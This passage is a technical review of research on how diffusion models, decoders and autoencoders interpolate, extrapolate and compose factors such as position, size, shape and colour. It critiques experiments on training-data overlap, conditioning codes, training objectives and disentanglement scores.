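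These limits moved with the training data. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 pixels worked from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 worked from 7 to at least 32. So the standard model's failures cannot be due only to the difficulty of drawing very large or very small circles on that canvas.

For position, accuracy fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the training area to 11% at 5.8 pixels. The models placed distant circles too far inwards, usually just outside the training area. This behaviour falls between copying, which would stop at the edge, and linear extrapolation. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not improve extrapolation for any factor by more than the variation between seeds.

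### How many combinations a model needs

To test composition, Sethi and colleagues built a grid of values for two factors at a time. They trained on a random share of the combinations and tested on the rest, with every individual value appearing somewhere in training. Neighbouring values differ by more than the tolerance, so every training image has at least one wrong value for any held-out combination, and copying one cannot produce a fully correct picture.

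The table gives the accuracy of the weaker factor in several pairs on unseen combinations, averaged over six seeds.

| Pair | Factor scored | 25% of combinations seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Colour and count | count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
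| Size and shape | size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

Most pairs eventually compose well, but some need far more examples than others. With a quarter of the combinations, colour and position were already at 97% or above, while rotation was almost always wrong when paired with position.

The errors behind the low scores at 25% often resemble copying. In the position and size models, the circle was in the right place 99.8% of the time but had the right size less than half the time. The grid had 20 training positions and five radii, so at this level a typical position appeared with only one or two of the radii. A network could learn to associate each position with the sizes it had seen there, then draw a circle of one of those sizes in the right place, regardless of the size requested.

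Models trained on more combinations also had more images and more training steps, which weakens the comparison across the columns. A second experiment with colour and shape kept the total number of images fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000. More combinations still improved accuracy, even though each one appeared in fewer images. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently improve it.

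Sethi and colleagues also varied the numbers of colours and shapes. When each shape appeared with an average of two colours, accuracy on new combinations was about 40%. With an average of four, it ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. The total number of combinations predicts the results almost as well as the number of colours per shape, and the experiment is too small to separate the two explanations.

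Shape and count are the exception to the general improvement. Even after training on 75% of the combinations, the models drew the right shape in only 10.0% of unseen cases and the right number of objects in 46.4%. In 79% of the pictures, objects touched and merged into a single outline that matched no shape. The correct spacing leaves only a few pixels between objects, so the models may have failed partly because they couldn't keep objects apart, rather than because they couldn't combine shape and count. But the same models scored 100% on the combinations they had trained on, so they could separate objects in those cases.

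### One factor out of range

A final set of tests moved one requested value outside its training range and left the others inside. If a network processes each factor independently from beginning to end, only the factor outside its range should suffer. One model received size, position, shape and colour together and trained on 75% of the combinations:

| Request | Size correct | Position correct | Shape correct | Colour correct |
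|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination, all values in range | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size out of range | 54.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position out of range | 79.5% | 0% | 32.0% | 100% |

An unfamiliar size affected only size, but an unfamiliar position affected both position and shape, even though the model had drawn every requested shape perfectly at familiar positions. This is behavioural evidence that the network couples shape to position. It comes from a single training run, but two models with three factors showed the same effect, and their shape accuracy fell to 20.4% and 59.9%.

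When position was out of range, size accuracy fell from near 100% to 8.9% in one set of models, and rotation accuracy fell to 54.4% in another. But position accuracy stayed at 100% when size or rotation was out of range.

When rotation was out of range, the models drew nearly every arrow at the nearest training angle. They had trained on only four angles, 90° apart, and their code for the angle did not wrap around. The arrow was always in the right place, even though roughly a quarter of the pairings of position and training angle were missing from the data, so copying whole images cannot fully explain this behaviour. The models seem to have replaced the unfamiliar angle and kept the position. The 2D stripe model may have done the same, but there, replacing the unfamiliar coordinate always gives a combination from the training data, so the results look the same as copied training images.

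The effect of position on shape is weaker evidence of where in the network the coupling occurs. In 65% of the four-factor model's pictures with only position out of range, the object was too malformed to match any shape. The network might encode the two factors separately in an early layer, and a later layer might still fail to draw a triangle at an unfamiliar position. Colour would survive such a failure, because a malformed object can still be red. Distinguishing this from a coupled code would require recording the activations and checking whether the part that encodes shape changes when the requested position goes out of range.

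## What decides how continuous the learned structure is

Diffusion models trained on similar images can differ in whether they fill gaps between the values in their training data. The random seed explains some of this difference, as it did in the rotation models. Researchers have also studied four influences that are more systematic: how much the training images overlap, how long the model trains, how the request is encoded, and the training objective. Most of their evidence comes from generated images, and only a few experiments examined hidden activations.

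### Overlap between training images

When discs fall at random on a sheet, most lie alone or in small clusters at first. As more land, the clusters merge, and around a critical density one connected cluster spans the sheet. Percolation theory studies this transition, which becomes sharper as the sheet gets larger.

Liang and colleagues suggest that training data behave in a similar way. Two blobs that overlap share dark pixels, which is evidence that their positions are close. If overlaps join most of the training images into one cluster, a network can learn how all the positions relate to each other. If the images form many separate clusters, the network should fail to learn a faithful map of the plane.

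To treat blobs as discs, Liang and colleagues needed a rule for when two of them touch. They inverted the images so that darkness became a positive number, multiplied two images a and b pixel by pixel, and computed

overlap = ‖√(a · b)‖ / ‖a‖

The overlap of a blob with itself is 1. Two blobs count as connected if their overlap exceeds 0.005, a threshold Liang and colleagues chose because it best matched their experiments.

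For blobs much wider than a pixel, with centres a distance D apart, the formula reduces to exp(−D²/16σ²), which is also the darkness of either blob halfway between the two centres. The threshold therefore makes each blob a disc that ends where the blob has faded to 0.5% of its full darkness, about one grey level out of 255. The disc has a radius of 4.6σ, so two blobs of the standard width count as connected even when their centres are nine pixels apart.

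The simulations used a grid of 1,024 whole-pixel positions. For each blob width, they kept a random fraction of the positions and measured the relative size of the largest connected cluster, averaged over five random draws. Liang and colleagues then trained models on fractions of the same grid. Each larger training set contained all the smaller ones, every width used the same positions, and every model trained on the same number of batches.

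As in the simulations, narrower blobs were harder for the models to learn from the same number of images. Other results matched the simulations less closely. The transition was gradual, even in the simulations, and accuracy varied widely between models. Liang and colleagues attribute this variation partly to the gradual transition and partly to randomness in training.

Blobs of width 0.1 are the clearest exception. Each is practically a single dark pixel, so neighbours on the grid don't overlap and never connect, however many positions the training set includes. Yet the models learned to draw them when trained on 80% or 90% of the positions. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise added during training, which they say makes the blobs effectively wider. The generated blobs were indeed wider than the real ones.

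This explanation is incomplete. The noise is independent at every pixel, so it can hide a blob but cannot move its darkness to neighbouring pixels. Any widening must come from the network. The network also receives the requested x and y as smooth codes, and could learn from them that 16 is next to 17 even if the two images have no dark pixel in common.

The accuracy score is also a weak test of percolation because it covers all 1,024 positions, including those in the training set. A model trained on 80% of the data would score 80% if it memorised its training images and failed everywhere else. Scoring only the missing positions would remove this effect.

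The wider blobs could not test the predicted transition either. With a threshold of 0.005, known percolation results give a critical fraction of about 20% of the positions for σ = 0.3, 6% for σ = 0.5 and 2% for σ = 1. The training fractions that Liang and colleagues mention run from 10% to 90%, so even the smallest training set would already be connected for all but the narrowest blobs.

The same threshold conflicts with their experiments on missing ranges. Blobs of standard width on opposite sides of a six-pixel gap have an overlap of 0.11, about twenty times the threshold, and the overlap is still 0.02 across eight pixels. Stripe images overlap even more. The threshold implies that the data remain connected across every gap, but Liang and colleagues report poor interpolation and representations that look increasingly disconnected. Overlap between training images is therefore not enough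 to produce a continuous code.

In their workshop paper, Liang and colleagues varied the blob width from 0.1 to 1.0 and found no strong link between width and performance. This counts against the idea that more overlap steadily improves the representation. A threshold in overlap fits the result better, because nearly all of those datasets would be connected anyway. However, the paper reports only the best of three runs for each setting, which could hide failures with narrow blobs.

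None of this measures the representation well. Liang and colleagues scored the images for the percolation experiment and showed UMAP pictures of layer 4. In the workshop paper they scored the UMAP pictures too, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Training time

The workshop paper also followed the models through 320,000 training steps. Liang and colleagues saw the same three phases at every blob width and spacing they tried:

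| Phase | UMAP picture of layer 4 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| A | no clear structure | no blob, several blobs, or one blob in the wrong place |
| B | a roughly two-dimensional sheet with the positions out of order | usually one blob in the wrong place, with an error that shrinks over time |
| C | an ordered two-dimensional sheet | one blob in the right place |

Longer training could make up for the slower learning from coarsely spaced positions.

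Liang and colleagues conclude that a good representation is key to good performance, but phase B has a more mundane explanation. They coloured the sheet by the requested position of the blob. If they read the activations at the last sampling step, as in the main study, the network's input already contained the misplaced blob. Activations that only tracked the visible blob would then form a two-dimensional sheet that looked disordered, because the blobs were not at the requested positions. Colouring the same points by the position of the drawn blob would show whether the representation itself was disordered.

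In the torus experiment, Liang and colleagues tracked the activations over time only by their effective dimension, which cannot show when the positions became ordered.

Images can improve abruptly even when the network is changing gradually. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied diffusion models that draw a single object with a requested shape, colour and size. It found that a model's success on a new combination depends on the product of its success rates on the separate properties. If a model gets each of three properties right half the time, it gets all three right in only 12.5% of images. At 80% per property the figure is 51%, and at 95% it is 86%. Steady progress on each property can therefore look like a sudden ability to combine them. The blob score has the same form, because an image counts only if x and y are both correct,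 though the effect is milder with two factors.

Judging a model by its outputs can also make it seem to learn something later than it did. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model can learn to control a property before ordinary prompts elicit that ability, and that interventions inside the model can elicit it earlier. A model that places blobs badly might therefore already have a usable representation of position.

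The training loss is no better as a guide. In the counting task of Sethi and colleagues, the loss stayed near 0.017 while one model went from drawing the right number of objects in 14% of images after 30,000 steps to 95% after 120,000 and 100% after about 200,000. These figures are for counts the model had trained on.

For data with structure at several scales, the amount of training may determine the largest scale at which a model learns that structure. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) analyses diffusion models trained on data from a simple grammar, in which high-level features expand into lower-level ones. The models learn the rules by grouping features that appear in similar contexts, much as word2vec groups words by their neighbours. Higher-level features have longer contexts, and the number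 of samples needed to identify a feature grows polynomially with the size of its context.

With a moderate amount of data, such a model produces output that is coherent up to a certain scale but not as a whole. Favero and colleagues found the predicted pattern in generated text and images, where the coherent stretches grew with training time and dataset size. This doesn't show that the pieces of a code for position would join up in the same way, although local order without global order resembles a piecewise code. The theory concerns features in a hierarchy, not the values of one factor, and Favero and colleagues tested only the models' output.

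### How much of the geometry comes from the request

Liang and colleagues supplied x and y as positional encodings placed side by side, so a layer that only passed its input along would look factorised. The separate subspaces for x and y at layer 4 therefore show only that training preserved a separation already present in the input.

The input may also explain why the learned codes are not aligned. A standard positional encoding turns a value v into pairs of numbers

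cos(ω_k v), sin(ω_k v), with ω_k = 10000^(−k/128) and k = 0, 1, …, 127

Sethi and colleagues used exactly these frequencies in one of their experiments, while Liang and colleagues do not state theirs. Applied to positions in pixels, with the vectors scaled to length 1, the formula gives these values:

| Distance between positions (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
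| Distance between vectors | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Cosine between one-pixel steps starting that far apart | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The code is smooth but bends quickly, and its vectors move apart rapidly over the first few pixels and slowly after that. It resembles the bump code with s = 1 in both respects, although its vectors for distant values remain more similar. The network's input therefore already lacks alignment.

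Still, layer 4 does not simply copy its input. The side-by-side encoding would pass the parallelism test perfectly, but the trained layer failed it. The encoding's effective dimension is about 6 over 32 positions, or 12 for x and y together, while the trained layer's is about 7. The closed loops probably also came from the pictures.

Most plausibly, the network inherited the separation of x from y, and perhaps the lack of alignment, from its input code for position, while training closed the loops and added some coupling. Repeating the torus tests on a network with a different input code for position would show how much is inherited. Nobody appears to have done this for a diffusion model.

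### Changing the conditioning code

Sethi and colleagues compared codes by their effect on the images. Their default is a linear embedding, which multiplies the requested value by learned weights and passes the result through a small network. The two alternatives replace the multiplication with either the sinusoidal formula above or a rotary embedding, which starts from a learned vector and rotates pairs of its coordinates by the angles ω_k v. The table shows the accuracy of each version on values beyond the training range.

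| Conditioning code | Size | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 51.5% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Rotary | 9.9% | 38.1% | 36.3% |
| Sinusoidal | 7.1% | 26.6% | 20.4% |
| Copying the nearest training value | 7.1% | 11.2% | 0% |

The comparison is clearest for size, where the model with the sinusoidal code did no better than copying. The linear code places a radius of 22 slightly further along the same line as 18 and 20, which gives the network some basis for continuing the trend, whereas the sinusoidal code represents it as a combination of angles that never occurred in training. The choice of code mattered much less for interpolated sizes, where the rotary version scored 95.3% and the linear version 96.8%.

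The results for the other two factors are harder to interpret. For rotation, only the linear version fully wraps around at 360°, so its advantage may come from the wrap and not from being linear. For count, the linear version's lead over the rotary version could be chance, because the linear version's results had a standard deviation of 34.5 points between seeds.

Sethi and colleagues plotted the linear and sinusoidal codes for size along their top three principal components. The linear code followed a smooth, nearly monotone path, while the sinusoidal code followed a winding one. They plotted the vector that enters the transformer and did not measure any later layer, so the experiment links the geometry of the input to the model's behaviour but does not show what happens to the representation in between.

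Replacing the number with a sentence stating it was a more drastic change, and it affected interpolation too. Sethi and colleagues encoded the sentence with CLIP, a network trained to match text with images. The model still drew every training size correctly, but its accuracy at the midpoints between them fell from 96.8% to 13.3%. Copying the nearest training size would have scored about 70%. For rotation, accuracy at the midpoints fell from 100% to 60.9%. Each factor was tested in only a single run, but the size result is hard to dismiss because the images were the same and neighbouring training radii were only one pixel apart. It is the strongest evidence that an ordered input helps a model treat a factor as continuous.

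Conditioning on text also hurts composition. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion transformer on Okawa and colleagues' three-property objects. When requests gave the properties as exact numbers, the model drew 98.4% of new combinations correctly. This fell to 65.6% with CLIP encodings of complete descriptions, and to 47.3% when some training descriptions left out a property. Part of the drop reflects poorer learning in general, because accuracy on the training combinations also fell, from 97.3% to about 75%.

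Farid and colleagues also kept numerical requests but made them less informative. Replacing the exact hue and size with two-valued labels made composition less reliable. Hiding each property from the request 10% of the time during training usually made composition fail, even though requests at test time were complete. In a typical error, the model drew the nearest familiar combination, such as a large red triangle instead of a large blue one.

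These findings complicate the claim that diffusion models interpolate poorly. Liang and colleagues' blob models combined a positional encoding with a U-Net, and both choices did badly in Sethi and colleagues' tests beyond the training range. With the linear code, a U-Net scored 21.2% on size, compared with 51.5% for the standard transformer of the same size, and 11.2% on rotation, the same as copying. Each experiment changed only one choice, so the effect of the two together is unknown. The U-Net was better than the transformer at counting, at 79.6%, so it isn't worse on every task.

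### What the network learns to predict

MaskGIT, one of the main alternatives to image generators trained to predict noise, first converts the image into a grid of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. During training, it uses some of the tokens to predict the most probable vocabulary entry for each missing one. This objective is *categorical* because a wrong token gets the same penalty whether or not it looks similar to the right one. Noise prediction is a *continuous* objective because its error is the distance between the predicted and actual noise.

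Farid and colleagues asked which differences between MaskGIT and a diffusion transformer affect composition. Their dataset has eight combinations of shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). They trained the models on four combinations, with 1,500 images each. Of the other four, three differ from the nearest training combination in one property and one differs in two. They used classifiers trained on all eight combinations to check whether each generated image had the requested properties.

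They used two intermediate models to separate the differences. Both hide part of the image during training, like MaskGIT, but predict continuous values. GIVT predicts a mixture of Gaussians for each missing piece, while MAR generates each piece with a small diffusion process. Replacing MaskGIT's categorical prediction with GIVT's Gaussian mixtures greatly improved performance on new combinations, and moving from GIVT to MAR gave a smaller improvement. So neither hiding parts of the image nor the lack of a diffusion process explains most of MaskGIT's failure.

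A second comparison used models that generate the image piece by piece in a fixed order. The two versions had the same architecture and data, but one predicted categories and the other predicted continuous values.

| Model | Objective | Training combinations | One property away | Two properties away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | continuous | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| MaskGIT | categorical | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |
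| Fixed order, Gaussian mixture | continuous | 90.2% | 64.1% | 46.9% |
| Fixed order, categories | categorical | 86.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |

Random guessing would get all three properties right in 12.5% of images. MaskGIT's 0.7% is far below that, so it must have systematically drawn something else. More training, a deeper network and different learning rates and batch sizes did not fix the problem, and neither did filling in the missing tokens in random order.

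The tokeniser, the network that compresses the image beforehand, mattered much less. A diffusion transformer eventually composed about equally well with a continuous tokeniser and with one trained to use a fixed vocabulary, although its ability grew gradually with the first and appeared more abruptly with the second. In the main experiments, the diffusion model received the second tokeniser's vectors before they were rounded to the vocabulary, so its input was continuous in both cases. A test on synthetic videos used the rounded tokens instead, which a learned layer turned back into vectors, and gave the same result.

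Farid and colleagues then added a continuous target to MaskGIT. Besides choosing tokens, the network had to predict the hidden activations of one part of the image from those of another, using a squared-error loss. MaskGIT got clearly better at generating new combinations of properties but still did worse than the diffusion transformer. The gain is uncertain on photographs of faces. For a combination two properties away from those in training, the most similar real photograph had the requested properties for 31 of 100 images with the extra target and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

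In the only part of the study that examined hidden units, Farid and colleagues identified the neurons most important for colour, switched them off and measured the drop in accuracy on new combinations. They then did the same for shape.

| Model | Neurons switched off | Drop on combinations that vary in colour | Drop on combinations that vary in shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the continuous target | colour | 38 points | 5 points |
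| With the continuous target | shape | 6 points | 41 points |
| Standard MaskGIT | colour | 18 points | 15 points |
| Standard MaskGIT | shape | 14 points | 17 points |

Colour and shape depended on largely different neurons in the model trained with the extra target, but not in the standard model. This is good evidence that the continuous target made the network more factorised, but it does not show whether the code for any one property became more continuous. Most of the factors in the study had only two labelled values, and no test withheld a range of hues or sizes. Farid and colleagues also did not repeat the measurement in the diffusion transformer, and they describe their explanation of why continuous objectives help as speculative.

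All diffusion models have a continuous objective, so having one cannot explain why some interpolate better than others. The choice of continuous objective might still matter. When Sethi and colleagues replaced noise prediction with flow matching, which trains the network to predict the direction from noise to image, average accuracy beyond the training range fell for all four factors, including from 68.0% to 51.0% for rotation and from 52.5% to 24.2% for count. Both of these differences are uncertain because the baseline's results varied widely between seeds.

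## Why a factorised input or layer does not guarantee composition

Researchers want factorised representations largely because they expect them to produce composition. If a model represents x = 16 and y = 5 separately, it should be able to draw a blob at (16, 5) even if training never paired the two values. This argument depends on three premises:

1. Some layer represents the factors separately, for unseen combinations as well as familiar ones.
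2. The later layers preserve that separation.
3. The network builds the picture from the separate parts by a rule that works for every combination.

If all three premises hold, the model should generate unseen combinations correctly. Most measurements of factorisation address only the first premise, often only for combinations in the training data.

### A decoder with perfect factors

Liang and colleagues (2025) guaranteed the first premise by building the factorised code by hand. Their network is a decoder that turns a position into an image of a blob in a single pass. It isn't a diffusion model, since it uses no noise or repeated steps. The main version has four convolutional layers, about 315,000 parameters and an output of 28 × 28 pixels. With bump-coded input, it receives 28 numbers for x and 28 for y.

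Liang and colleagues withheld from training every blob centred in a large square, either in the middle of the canvas or in a corner. Each x and each y in that square still appeared in training, paired with other values, so asking the model for a blob centred there tests composition.

The decoder failed this test with all four input codes: one-hot units, bumps, positional encodings and ramps. With some codes it could draw a blob just inside the square, where it overlapped blobs in the training data. Further in, the decoder drew several blobs instead of one. Fully connected networks behaved similarly. A perfectly factorised input is therefore not enough for composition, at least in networks like these.

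### What the decoder draws instead

Each extra blob tends to have either the requested x or the requested y. Suppose the missing square runs from 10 to 18 in both directions. For a request of (14, 14), the decoder might draw one blob at (14, 9) and another at (9, 14), which are both positions in the training data.

Liang and colleagues describe the result as a superposition of memorised images. They checked this by feeding the decoder averaged inputs. If x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the training codes for x and y, then for requests in the missing square

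output(x, y) ≈ output(x, ȳ) + output(x̄, y)

They also compared the pictures with a simple kernel:

K = κ_x + κ_y − κ_x · κ_y

Here κ_x is 1 if two positions have the same x and 0 otherwise, and κ_y does the same for y. The kernel K acts as a logical "or", equal to 1 if at least one coordinate matches and 0 if neither does. The pixel overlaps between the decoder's pictures showed a similar pattern.

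On a 28 × 28 grid with a 10 × 10 square missing from the training data, each position in the square shares one coordinate with 36 training positions, 18 with the same x and 18 with the same y. Together these form a cross with its centre missing, and the blob should be in that centre. To draw it, the decoder has to apply an "and" condition, making a pixel dark only if it is close to both the requested x and the requested y.

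Liang and colleagues mainly attribute the failure to later layers mixing x and y again, which would mean the second premise fails. The superposition formula fits a failure of the third premise better. It adds a term that depends only on x to one that depends only on y, so the wrong pictures are additive. The "or" kernel is also close to that of a factorised one-hot input, which gives 2 if both coordinates match, 1 if only one matches and 0 if neither does. In the missing square, the decoder still seems to handle x and y separately, but it adds their effects when it should multiply them.

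### Do the later layers lose the separation?

Some mixing of x and y is unavoidable when the target is a blob, because the finished picture couples them. The second premise therefore can't hold all the way to the output for a blob, although it can for crossing stripes. Composition would still be possible under a weaker version of the premise, in which later layers may combine x and y as long as they do so in the same way everywhere.

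Liang and colleagues tracked the mixing by fitting linear probes for x and y at each layer and computing the Jacobian score, which measures whether small steps in x and y move the representation in perpendicular directions. Both scores fell gradually with depth. The Jacobian score dropped more sharply in shallow decoders with ramp inputs, perhaps because these must expand two numbers into an image in only a few layers. Factorisation declined more in the fully connected networks. The convolutional decoders also heavily distorted the local area of the representation, especially inside the missing square.

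The cause of the failure is hard to determine from these scores. A decoder that drew every blob correctly would score close to 1 on both measures at its last layer, apart from blobs near the edge, because a probe could recover x by weighting each pixel by its column number, and small shifts of the blob in x and y would change the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space. A low score at the last layer therefore mostly confirms that the pictures are wrong. A decline in the earlier layers is more informative, but it could accompany the failure without causing it.

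Liang and colleagues also argue that the layers would have to warp the representation, because the inputs fill a whole square and the network must deform it to match training images that have a hole in the middle. But the training inputs have the same hole, because no training example uses a position inside it. The mismatch appears only when someone tests the network on positions inside the hole.

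A side experiment on rotation counts against warping as a general explanation. Liang and colleagues trained a convolutional network to draw a single handwritten 4 at different angles, leaving out angles between 160° and 200°. At the omitted angles, the network produced something very like a pixel-by-pixel blend of the images at 160° and 200°. Yet UMAP plots of its layers showed a smooth curve with no obvious deformation. UMAP can hide distortion, but a network seems able to superpose memorised images even when its representation looks intact.

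### Turning each coordinate into a picture

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the decoder compose. In both, the network first turns each coordinate into a separate image, then combines the images.

The first method changes the architecture and the loss:

1. Both x and y enter as one-hot codes, with 28 units each.
2. Each unit has its own 28 × 28 matrix of learned weights, which serves as a picture for that value. A request for (14, 5) selects the picture for x = 14 and the picture for y = 5.
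3. Further layers turn the two pictures into the final image.
4. During training, two penalties keep the matrices simple.

The penalties rely on writing each matrix W as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a vertical profile v and a horizontal profile u:

W_ij = Σ_n λ_n · v_n(i) · u_n(j)

The first penalty is the entropy of the weights λ_n², scaled to sum to 1. It is low when a few patterns dominate, so it pushes the matrix towards low rank. The second is the variance of the entries within each v and each u, which discourages the network from memorising individual rows and columns.

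Without the penalties, the picture for a given x deteriorated where it crossed the missing region. With both penalties, it became a clear band that continued through the region, and the decoder composed successfully even when the missing region was a corner.

Liang and colleagues then tested the penalties separately. With neither penalty, the decoder had the lowest error on trained positions and the highest in the missing region. The entropy penalty alone helped only slightly. The variance penalty alone greatly improved the missing region but raised the error on trained positions. Using both gave the best results in the missing region and kept the error on trained positions low.

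Their explanation emphasises low rank, but this comparison suggests that the variance penalty accounts for most of the effect. One possible reason is that a vertical stripe with a gap has rank one, just like an unbroken stripe, since both are the product of one vertical and one horizontal profile. Encouraging low rank therefore does not push the network to fill the gap. The variance penalty does, because a vertical profile without a gap has less variance.

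The second method changes only the training data. Liang and colleagues added single stripes, one for each x and one for each y, and set the other coordinate to −1 in the input. A decoder trained on these 2N images alone drew both stripes when given an unseen pair of coordinates. As they added blobs from outside the missing corner, the crosses inside it turned into proper blobs. In a network trained on stripes and 50 blobs, the first layer contained stripe-like patterns, and units in later layers each responded to a single small area.

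Adding stripes to the training data also reduced the number of examples needed. For decoders trained only on blobs, the number needed to place 90% of images correctly grew roughly with N³, where N is the width of the canvas. With stripes, it grew roughly with N. The mixed training set contained about 7N blobs and 2N stripes, or some 250 images for a canvas 28 pixels wide.

Liang and colleagues conclude that a network composes when it represents the separate factors in the same space as its output. Their results also fit a simpler explanation. If the missing square is much wider than a blob, the pixels in its middle are white in every training image, so the decoder may learn to leave them white. Stripes darken those pixels in some images, and the variance penalty extends the internal stripes across them. Training on images that darken the missing region without isolating x or y, such as diagonal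 stripes, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Why stripes alone worked here but not in the diffusion model

These results differ from those of the group's 2024 diffusion models, for which single stripes were not enough without some partial crossings.

| | Diffusion model (2024) | Decoder (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing process | many denoising steps | a single pass |
| Where the position enters | every block of the U-Net | the first layer only |
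| Label for the missing coordinate of a stripe | a position in an invisible margin | −1 |
| Result of training on stripes alone | usually one of the two requested stripes | both stripes |
| Accuracy threshold for the scaling test | 60% | 90% |
| Images needed with blobs only | about N² | about N³ |
| Images needed with stripes added | about N | about N |

The labels may explain part of the difference. With bump inputs, a coordinate of −1 is just off the end of the scale, so the half of the decoder's input that encodes it is nearly empty. A network that tends to add its responses to x and y, which gives the wrong result for blobs, would then draw a correct cross from two stripes without having learned anything about crossings. In the diffusion model, a position in the margin has a code as strong as any other, so replacing it with a visible position is not the same as adding a second stripe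 to an empty input.

It may also matter that the diffusion network receives the unfinished image at each step. If every training image contains one stripe, the network can learn to treat an image with one stripe as complete and remove any trace of a second. The decoder never receives its own output, so it can't make this mistake. This would also explain why a few partial crossings at the border were enough to correct the diffusion model. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation, although giving the diffusion model the decoder's labels would be a simple first test.

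The steeper scaling for blobs may come from the stricter threshold, since a model that drew none of the withheld blobs might have passed the 2024 test but not a test with a 90% threshold. The architectures also differ, so the exponents aren't directly comparable. A canvas has only N² whole-pixel positions, so a training set that grows with N³ must eventually include finer positions or repeated images.

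In 2024, Liang and colleagues took the benefit of stripes as evidence that the model had learned factorised representations. They revised this interpretation in 2025, arguing that factorised representations were not enough and that stripes help because the network learns from them to draw each factor separately in the image.

### Earlier evidence from variational autoencoders

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a failure like the decoder's in variational autoencoders. The models were trained on two collections of artificial images. dSprites contains black-and-white figures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position, and 3DShapes shows a coloured object in a simple room. Different training objectives pushed the models towards disentanglement to different degrees, and the models then had to reconstruct images with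 combinations of properties withheld from training.

The amount of data withheld from training made a large difference. Montero and colleagues divided each of the five factors in dSprites into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations. When they withheld one combination, every model succeeded. When they withheld all squares in the right half of the image, about a sixth of the data, every model failed. The more disentangled models usually replaced the square with another shape they had learned at that position, while the entangled ones drew a vague blob in the right place.

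One model had no encoder and received the true factor values directly, much like the 2025 decoder. It had a lower numerical error than the other models but still didn't draw the missing squares. Montero and colleagues concluded that all the models relied on overall similarity to the training images. Some of the models' occasional successes support this. In 3DShapes, they had seen an oblong object in green but not in cyan or magenta, and they handled it better in cyan, which is closer to green.

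Reconstruction might do little to make a model use its factors separately, so Montero and colleagues also designed a harder task. The model received two images and an instruction, such as to give the object in the first image the shape of the one in the second. The table shows the results on dSprites. The disentanglement score measures how cleanly the latent variables divide the factors between them, with a maximum of 1. The error is the negative log-likelihood of the correct image, so lower is better.

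| Withheld from training | Disentanglement score | Error in training | Error on withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A whole range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Values beyond the training range | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The last row tests extrapolation, which no factorised code guarantees. The middle row matters most for composition because the model learned a fairly disentangled code and still failed. But its disentanglement score was lower than the others, so this result alone does not show whether a cleaner code would have helped.

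Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested recognition instead of drawing. They trained autoencoders on a random 10% of the combinations in dSprites and in a set of photographs of a robot arm holding objects. They then froze each network, fitted linear models to its representations using 100 to 1,000 labelled images, and measured how well those models predicted the factors of unseen combinations.

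None of the four disentanglement scores tested was positively correlated with performance on dSprites, and some were negatively correlated. A penalty with strength β encourages disentanglement. Raising β tended to improve the disentanglement scores but made predictions worse, and removing the penalty usually worked best. A likely confounder is that the penalty also limits how much information passes through the network. Predictions may have got worse because the representation lost detail, even if better separation would otherwise have helped.

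The test is also easier than one that withholds all squares on the right. In dSprites, 1,920 images show a square at any given x, and a random tenth of them is still 192. The linear models were therefore tested on new combinations of all five factor values, but almost never on a new pairing of two values.

### Separation that fails on unseen combinations

The first premise can fail even when the disentanglement score is high. The year after the original study, Montero, Bowers and colleagues, in *Lost in Latent Space*, examined where the autoencoders went wrong. They used the two-image task to obtain models with alignment scores typically above 0.95, then looked at how the encoders represented the withheld combinations. The encoders separated the factors cleanly for training images, but they often placed the withheld combinations among familiar ones, far from where their factor values should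 have put them.

The decoder did not cause these errors. Encoders trained only to report the true factor values made similar mistakes, as did encoders that Montero and colleagues retrained on restricted data alongside a frozen decoder that had learned from the full dataset. A diffusion model that receives x and y as numbers avoids this problem because it doesn't have to infer them from an image. Its hidden layers could still fail in the same way, so factorisation scores should include held-out combinations.

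The models did compose some factors, correctly combining unseen pairs of floor and wall colours, and unseen pairs of object shape and background colour. Montero and colleagues call such factors *non-interactive*, because they control different pixels. Shape and position are *interactive*, because both help determine whether a given pixel belongs to the object. The third premise is easy to satisfy for non-interactive factors, because the network can learn each part of the image independently. For interactive factors, the network has to learn how they work together.

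Diffusion models follow a similar order, composing stripes better than blobs, and colour with position more easily than shape with position.

### Do the scores measure the wrong thing?

The weak link between disentanglement scores and composition might be due to a problem with the scores rather than with disentanglement. Researchers may be measuring the wrong layer. The training penalty and the scores both target the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, but Xu and colleagues found that the layers just before or after it usually supported better predictions.

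The scores may also measure the wrong property. Scores based on one coordinate per factor can give a low value to a perfectly factorised code, and any score calculated only from familiar combinations misses the encoder errors reported in *Lost in Latent Space*.

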